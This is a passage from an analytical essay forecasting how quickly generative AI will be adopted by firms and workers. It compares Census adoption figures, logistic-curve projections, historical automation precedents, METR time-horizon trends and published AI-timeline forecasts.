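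By one measure, AI use is already ahead of that path. In mid-2026, less than four years after ChatGPT's release, 40 to 45% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs. But Arnon's projection depends on the share of worthwhile tasks that AI performs, and a worker who asks a chatbot one question a week counts as a user but hardly changes that share.

A survey of AI researchers implies an even longer delay. Its median dates, cited in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), are 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The gap of 69 years is close to the 61 years AT&T took to replace its last manual exchange after its engineers had recommended automatic switching. Such gaps can be long because full automation depends on the slowest adopter. However, the survey is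 from 2023, and a change of wording can move its answers by 10 to 15 years, so the gap is a poor estimate of any particular lag.

At the fast end, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues describe a scenario in *AI 2027* (2025) in which AI takes over programming at a leading AI company in 2027 and helps to create superintelligence within the year. They gave 2027 as the most likely single year, with median dates somewhat later. They have since tracked two milestones. An "automated coder" exists once an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding, and a "superhuman AI researcher" is roughly the equivalent for its research staff. Both milestones describe adoption by companies that built the model themselves, so a single organisation makes the decision and the assumed lag before adoption is close to zero.

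Their dates have moved several times:

| Date of revision | Change |
|---|---|
| February 2026 | Measurable progress in 2025 was at about 65% of the scenario's pace (raised to about 75% in July) |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Dates became slightly earlier |
| November 2026 | All the forecasters expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 |

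The first three revisions come from *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). The last comes from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which responded to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a report by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, and guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

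Tom Davidson, who studies how quickly AI could take off, drew a more limited conclusion from the same report in *Updates from METR report* (2026). He describes a loop in which better AI does more research, which produces better AI. He took the report as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow it. The loop runs inside AI companies and does not include the time their customers take to adopt AI.

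The two camps could both be right for several years, because they are mostly forecasting different events. An AI company could replace its researchers in 2027 while a typical insurer is still testing claims software in 2035. The camps disagree about whether AI good enough to replace those researchers would also shorten the insurer's delay.

### Extending the Census figures

The Census Bureau's survey of firms is the best available starting point for a forecast. The two wordings of its question about AI give almost the same logistic growth rate, k, if adoption is assumed to level off at 100% of firms.

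| Wording | First result | Last result | Years between | k per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Producing goods or services | 3.7%, September 2023 | 10%, October 2025 | 2.1 | 0.51 |
| Any business function | 17.3%, November 2025 | 25.0%, November 2026 | 0.96 | 0.49 |

Firms' plans point to a similar rate. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, and that firms' answers implied 22% would use it within six months, a rate of 0.50 a year. Actual use was 19.5% in early May and 24.6% in early October, so that projection was roughly right.

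At this rate, the takeover time is about 9 years. The next table starts from 25.0% in November 2026 and compares that forecast with ones that assume lower ceilings and slower growth. Two of the three slower rates come from Grubler's most common range of takeover times, 15 to 30 years. The third comes from the 28-year curve that best fits computer use in American jobs.

| Assumption | Ceiling | Takeover time | Share in November 2027 | Half of firms | 90% of ceiling |
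|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current growth | 100% | 9 years | 35% | 2029 | 2033 |
| Current growth | 60% | 7.4 years | 34% | 2030 | 2031 |
| Current growth | 40% | 5.4 years | 32% | never | 2028 |
| Grubler, fast end | 100% | 15 years | 31% | 2030 | 2038 |
| Grubler, slow end | 100% | 30 years | 28% | 2034 | 2049 |
| Computers at work | 60% | 28 years | 27% | 2039 | 2042 |

Half of American firms could therefore be using AI in 2029, in 2039 or never.

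The slower rates require growth in use to slow suddenly. With a takeover time of 15 years, use would have risen from 17.3% to only about 22% in the past year, instead of 25%. Such a slowdown is possible, since growth in computer use at work fell by more than half after 1993. A Census result below 30% in November 2027 would suggest that one had happened. A result of 34 or 35% would count against a slowdown, but would be almost no evidence of whether use will level off at 60% or at 100%.

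A ceiling of 40% looks too low for some groups of firms. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 50 to 60% of very large firms in information, professional services and finance used AI a year ago. But such firms are a tiny fraction of all firms, and a business with three employees may never have a reason to report AI use to the Census Bureau.

The forecast depends as much on which firms are counted as on which curve is fitted. Epoch AI fitted an S-curve to payments by Ramp's customers, adjusted for the mix of industries, and projected that about 80% of businesses would be paying for AI by 2028. The Census curve with a ceiling of 100% gives just under half at the end of that year.

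All these dates are for any use of AI by a firm, even if one employee drafts one advertisement with it every two weeks. They don't predict how much work AI will do. The closest measure of that is the share of American working hours that involve generative AI, though AI doesn't necessarily do the work in those hours. The share is also far too erratic to extrapolate. It rose from 4.1% in August 2024 to 6.3% in May 2026, then fell to 5.3% in August. If the ceiling is 100%, a curve through the first two figures reaches half of all hours in 2036, while a curve through the first and last reaches half around 2048, so one quarterly survey moves the date by more than a decade.

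### Why AI might spread faster than earlier machines

People already have the devices and networks they need to use AI. They can also switch to a new model without new equipment, whereas an office with an old Burroughs machine had to buy another to get a better one. According to Epoch AI, nearly all paid use of Anthropic's models through other companies' software moves to the latest version within two months.

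Narayanan and Kapoor reply in the guide that having access to AI is different from using it. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on a given day. They estimate that instant access has sped up diffusion only slightly. They also note that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, then apparently took about a year to add another 100 million. But growth later sped up, and Epoch AI cites figures of about 350 million users in December 2024 and 500 million in April 2025.

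Existing devices and networks are a good reason to expect AI to spread faster than the 28-year curve for computers. But AI has had this advantage since ChatGPT came out, so the growth rate in the Census figures already includes its effect, and a forecaster who raises that rate to account for existing devices counts it twice.

Being able to use plain language should also reduce the training people need. Comptometer operators went to special schools, and telephone callers had to learn to dial, but anyone who can write a request can use a chatbot. Removing even a small decision can help. The use of "thinking" models rose dramatically when OpenAI made ChatGPT choose between models automatically. Users still have to notice when an answer is wrong, though. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reviewed experiments in which inexperienced workers gained the most on simple tasks.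 Some of them were submitting the AI's output unchanged, which is fine for a product description but dangerous for a tax return. Workers gained more when they knew the project well and judged their own abilities accurately.

Another argument for faster adoption is that one AI system can do many tasks. A firm that buys AI to write advertisements can try it on contracts the next day at almost no extra cost, whereas an adding machine could not route calls. The personal computer is the closest precedent, and it supports this argument only weakly. It could also run any program, and many clerical workers started word processing on machines their offices already had. Yet only about 16% of American workers used a spreadsheet 18 years after VisiCalc went on sale. AI doesn't need a separate program for each task, so further uses should follow more quickly, but someone still has to decide that it is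 good enough for each one.

The most distinctive argument is that AI can do part of the work of complementary investment, which delayed earlier machines. It can write the software that connects two databases, convert old records and draft new procedures, whereas an adding machine could not help an office rearrange its files.

AI's ability to do such work is growing very fast. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes skilled people, and a model's "time horizon" is the length of task it completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that time horizons on mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, which is about a tenfold increase each year. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. If the trend continues, they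 will reach a working month (about 170 hours) in autumn 2027 and a working year (about 2,000 hours) in autumn 2028.

Those dates don't depend much on METR's exact measurements. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but at the current pace that would shift the dates by about four months.

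As with machine translation, an AI that succeeds half the time saves work only if its output can be checked quickly enough. Suppose a task takes a person 27 hours and the person must redo it whenever the AI fails. If checking takes 2 hours, the average is 2 + 0.5 × 27 = 15.5 hours, a saving of over 40%. If checking requires 20 hours of reading the same documents, the average is 33.5 hours, which is longer than doing the task without AI.

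Models are also weaker at the work that is hardest to check. METR asked them to design new tests for AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Connecting databases is mostly checkable, because someone can confirm that the records arrived intact, but it is much harder to check a decision about which department should give up its own system.

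Suppose a firm needs 24 months to bring in AI, with 10 months of programming and data conversion and 14 months of negotiating contracts, getting approvals and retraining staff. If AI does the first part ten times as fast, the project takes 15 months, and even if AI does it instantly, the project takes 14. The guide's description of OpenAI sending its own engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere suggests that, in 2025 at least, people were still doing much of the work of fitting AI into firms.

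### Why the old delays might persist

Many tasks are useful only in combination. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* quotes the economist Matt Clancy, who compares invention to a class project in which nobody may leave until everyone has finished. If AI does nine parts in a minute but the tenth still takes a student an hour, the whole class still has to stay for the hour. AT&T had the same problem with dial switches, which also required new telephones, numbers and bills.

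Partial automation seems to have sped up at least one kind of work, contrary to the strict version of this argument, in which it brings no acceleration at all. If METR's estimate is correct, Anthropic's research sped up considerably while people were still doing part of it. Davidson makes this point against economists who expected stronger bottlenecks, but adds that stronger bottlenecks may still appear later. AI research is also an easy case, because Anthropic can reorganise its own work without asking suppliers, regulators or customers.

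Interdependence between tasks is hard to study in experiments. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues classify tasks by the knowledge they require, how clear the goal is, how much they depend on other tasks and how much context they need. More than 70% of the experiments they reviewed tested simple, well-defined tasks. Productivity rose by 20 to 60% in controlled trials but only by 15 to 30% in field experiments. Traditional companies often changed their organisation little, even when individual workers became faster. A forecaster who uses the figure from controlled trials and assumes that the rest of the firm will adjust is likely to predict deployment too early.

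Liability gives firms another reason to delay deployment. The guide cites American Medical Association surveys that found most doctors used AI, often for tasks such as transcribing notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% a year earlier. Malpractice law, professional codes and medical device regulation all discourage doctors from letting AI make the decision.

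Earlier automation suggests that liability limits how much people delegate to a tool more than whether they use it. Radiologists adopted computer-aided detection quickly under a rule that they read every image themselves, and mortgage lenders accepted automated underwriting once Freddie Mac promised to buy the loans the software approved. Software companies could offer similar guarantees for AI, but they would first need records of how often it fails, which take time to build up.

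A lack of data can slow AI deployment. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Ajeya Cotra summarises Arvind Narayanan's argument that products such as self-driving cars and travel-booking agents have to fail in real conditions before they can improve. Developers must wait for those failures, and customers may not want to be test subjects. Much office work also depends on information that a model cannot see, such as a promise someone made to a client by telephone. However, once a firm has put its records in order and given AI access to them, the next task should need less preparation, so poor data may delay a firm's first serious use of AI by years but its tenth by only a few weeks.

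Fitting a general model to a particular job can also cost more than it saves. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* gives the example of a bakery with five bakers, each paid $48,000 a year. Checking ingredients by eye takes about 6% of their time, so a camera system that did it perfectly would save about $14,000 a year, far less than it would cost to build. An industrial bakery with hundreds of workers could afford the same system.

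A study of 414 visual tasks in American jobs found that, at the costs of the time, firms could profitably automate only 23% of this work, measured by pay. Even a firm with 5,000 employees could profitably automate less than a tenth of its own visual work. But if a supplier sold one system to a whole industry at a competitive price, the profitable share would rise to as much as 88%.

This is the threshold model again, with tasks that vary enormously in size. A few tasks would justify a system costing $100 million, while others wouldn't justify one costing $1,000. If the cost of a finished system halved every year, it would take about 17 years to fall from the first amount to the second. An exponential fall in cost therefore produces only a roughly linear rise in the share of work worth automating.

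The 23% figure may not apply to today's models. The study assumed that a firm would train a vision model for each task, whereas a baker can now send a photograph of the flour to a general model with a few lines of instructions. The bakery would still have to measure how often the model misses a bad batch, but that costs much less than building a system.

The Penn Wharton forecast uses the 23% from the same study, which Arnon treats as the share of tasks that firms will eventually automate. Using 88% instead would raise the share of GDP affected by AI from 9% to about 35%. Arnon lets the affected share rise to around 15% over two decades as costs fall and exposed industries grow, but the forecast still depends heavily on an estimate for computer vision.

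### Many tasks with different start dates

Liability and customisation costs vary by task, so AI will become worth using for some tasks years before others. Total deployment is the sum of the tasks' separate adoption curves. Machine translation spread this way, and was used for weather bulletins decades before it was used for commercial text.

The table shows four kinds of task that each make up a quarter of the work. Each has a takeover time of 8 years, but their midpoints are five years apart.

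| Year | Task A | Task B | Task C | Task D | All work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| 5 | 50% | 6% | 0% | 0% | 14% |
| 10 | 94% | 50% | 6% | 0% | 38% |
| 15 | 100% | 94% | 50% | 6% | 62% |
| 20 | 100% | 100% | 94% | 50% | 86% |
| 25 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94% | 98% |

The total climbs in an almost straight line from year 5 to year 20, by about 24 percentage points every five years. Its takeover time is 17 years, twice that of any single task. If the midpoints were further apart, the total would rise in steps, with pauses that could be mistaken for a limit.

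Early growth is a misleading guide to such a total. A logistic curve fitted to years 0 and 5 predicts that AI will do half of the work by year 9 and 90% by year 14. In the example, AI doesn't reach half until the middle of year 12, or 90% until year 21. The curve rises too fast because the early figures come almost entirely from task A.

Rapid progress in AI would make the biggest difference by shortening the gaps between start dates. If the four midpoints were one year apart instead of five, the takeover time for all work would fall from 17 years to about 8.5. It could not fall below 8 unless the automation of individual tasks also spread faster. Even if a model could suddenly do every task, each bank and hospital would still have to decide to use it, check it and rearrange the work.

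Suppose the fast forecasts are right about capability, and AI becomes good and cheap enough for nearly all office tasks between 2027 and 2030. The six earlier automations that reached half of their users or workload took 4 to 28 years from the first usable product, with a median of 12. At the fastest rate, AI would reach half of a typical task's volume between 2031 and 2034, and at the median rate between 2039 and 2042. Including the three technologies that had not reached half when their records ended raises the median to about 19 years, which moves the median estimate to between 2046 and 2049. To reach half by 2030, AI would have to spread through most office work at least as fast as Loan Prospector spread through Freddie Mac's purchases, without a single dominant buyer to push it.
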